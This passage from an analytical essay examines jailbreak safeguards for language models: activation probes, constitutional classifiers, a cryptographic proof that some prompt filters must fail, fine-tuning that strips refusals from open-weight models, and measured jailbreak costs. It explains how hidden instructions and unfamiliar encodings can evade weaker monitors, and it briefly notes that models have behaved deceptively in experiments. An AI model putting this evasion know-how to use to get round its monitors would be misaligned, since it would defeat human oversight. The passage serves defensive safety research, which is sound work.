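where training sets the weights w and the constant b. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, and the probe treats the passage as harmless. They also make training concentrate on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Otherwise, the probe would learn to suspect the harmless opening of every answer that later became harmful.

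A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations.

On about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming, the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 reduced attack success to about 1.4%, nearly as low as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse when it read fewer layers, and it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores:

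$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

It is unclear whether such a probe counts as an external safeguard. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and the developer can replace it at any time. But a new version of the model produces different activations, so the developer may have to retrain the probe for each one. This weakens the argument that developers can work on external safeguards independently of the model.

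A probe also depends on the model's representations, because it couldn't separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones if a jailbreak made both produce the same activations. The low success rate therefore suggests that the saved attacks usually left usable signs of harm in the activations. But this probe, like Zhang and colleagues', reads the answer as well as the prompt, so its results don't show whether the model encodes a disguised request as harmful.

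### Whether the classifier shares the weakness

A classifier made from a language model could have the same weakness as the model it guards. The first constitutional classifiers are a good test of this because Sharma and colleagues made them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. The classifiers and the model probably began with very similar representations. If the harm in jailbreaks did not show up in those representations, the classifiers should often have missed it too.

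The safeguards outside the model stopped most attacks that got past safety training. This resembles the thought experiment in which a developer keeps the encoding and changes the training, and the result favours the explanation that jailbreaks come from flaws in safety training. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning may have changed the encoding, and the output classifier had the advantage of seeing the answer.

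The 44% refusal rate could still support the representation-level explanation, which predicts a trade-off of this kind. But the high rate was avoidable. With better training data and thresholds, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers covered the same kinds of weapon while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, and fewer of the saved attacks succeeded. Those attacks weren't designed against the improved classifiers, so this advantage may shrink when attackers adapt.

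A second safeguard is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the model and its classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than combining the two separate classifiers. They used the test data to choose how much weight to give each score, which exaggerates the benefit a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

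Classifiers also have gaps in coverage. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of transforming the text generally improved detection, as the surface-level explanation would predict. Small classifiers may still understand less than the model they guard, which was Wei and colleagues' concern about filters. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading AI systems, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that an attacker could converse with the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't read.

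Angell and colleagues' argument about imitation could apply to classifiers too, since an attacker might record which prompts a classifier blocks and train a copy of it. This would be riskier for the attacker than copying a model from its harmless answers, because they would have to send many prompts that the classifier flags, and the company could ban their account.

### A proof that some filters must fail

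An objection from cryptography applies even to a filter with no gaps in its training. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are models no efficient prompt filter can protect. More precisely, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

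The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where p and q are large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes apparently has to start with r and square it t times, one step after another. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

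As a toy example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60. The creator can therefore get the answer by calculating 2⁴ = 16, while everyone else has to perform ten squarings. With realistic sizes, t can be large enough that the model has time to finish the squarings but the filter doesn't.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with a key that depends on the puzzle's answer. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random numbers. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker gives it the puzzle and encrypted text instead, and the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent one. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

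The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers consider plausible, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. Ball, Gluch and colleagues also prove versions for slower filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker by using a secret or public key. Another version covers filters that may rewrite a prompt before passing it on, provided that a sufficiently robust way to watermark text exists.

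These theorems prove only that filtering fails for some possible models, not for all of them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues accept that the model they construct is contrived, but they point out that models have already behaved deceptively in experiments and that attackers have exploited weaknesses which once seemed theoretical. In 2016, for example, one such flaw let thieves take more than $60 million from programs on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. These are good reasons to take the theorem seriously for a model that nobody trusts, but they give little reason to expect an ordinary chatbot to solve puzzles hidden in the word choices of a prompt.

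An output classifier can catch an openly harmful answer even when a prompt filter misses the hidden instruction that led to it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues also have a theorem about output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. But the theorem relies on answers whose harm is hidden by the same method, and they acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. An attacker who wants weapon instructions needs an answer that someone can read or decode. Output classifiers are still imperfect, since disguised answers defeated the first constitutional classifiers without using cryptography.

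Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. In their construction, the model has to decrypt the harmful instruction before following it. A probe, which reads the model's activations, might detect the decrypted instruction without having to decrypt it itself. Their theorem is therefore a better argument for monitoring activations than for abandoning screening.

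The proof also doesn't help explain why ordinary jailbreaks work. In the proof, the filter fails because it doesn't have enough time to do a calculation, regardless of how the model was trained or how it encodes text.

### Models that anyone can run

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the external safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute adds that cheap, basic techniques can remove trained refusal from these models, and that the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

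Circuit breakers and data filtering build protection into the model, but someone with the parameters can train the model further. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection.

Classifiers on commercial models can still be useful even though open-weight models exist. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when dangerous abilities become widely available, giving society time to prepare. The delay may be short, since a 2026 evaluation by the Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as commercial models released four to seven months earlier.

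### How much safeguards now cost attackers

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the effort an attack takes is more informative than whether it eventually succeeds. Its 2025 report compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the older system with a publicly known method. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

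This comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. The Institute found much weaker protection in some other recent systems, and often in the same system for other kinds of request. It attributes the progress to additional safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the progress can't be credited to external classifiers alone.

More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

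Results from 2026 show both progress and its limits. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models and found that it varied by more than a factor of 100. The researchers found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break.

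That result doesn't mean GPT-5.6 Sol was secure against experts. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's July 2026 system card (a document describing a model's tests and safeguards) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before the GPT-5.6 models launched. The testers developed some of them within hours, but they had extensive grey-box access, so they knew more about the system than an ordinary user would. The two results may differ simply because the testers had different skills and access and tried different requests.

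Safeguards inside the model are improving too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, and credited new safety training methods. This is the company's own assessment, but it is evidence against the idea that only external safeguards can still improve.

Attacks have so far become harder for reasons that don't depend much on which explanation of jailbreaks is correct. A classifier, like a circuit breaker, can stop a harmful answer in either case, and extra layers of defence and quick repairs also make attacks harder.

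Which explanation is right matters more for how long this progress can continue. If classifiers fail because of gaps in coverage, developers can train them on each new jailbreak and gradually make others harder to find. If some harmful exchanges have nearly the same representations as harmless ones in both the model and the classifier, developers will eventually have to refuse more ordinary requests to block more attacks. Constitutional classifiers haven't clearly reached that limit, since refusals fell sharply between the first version and its successors without an obvious loss of security. Developers could test for the limit by keeping the refusal rate fixed, retraining the classifier after each round of attacks, and measuring whether the next round takes experts longer.
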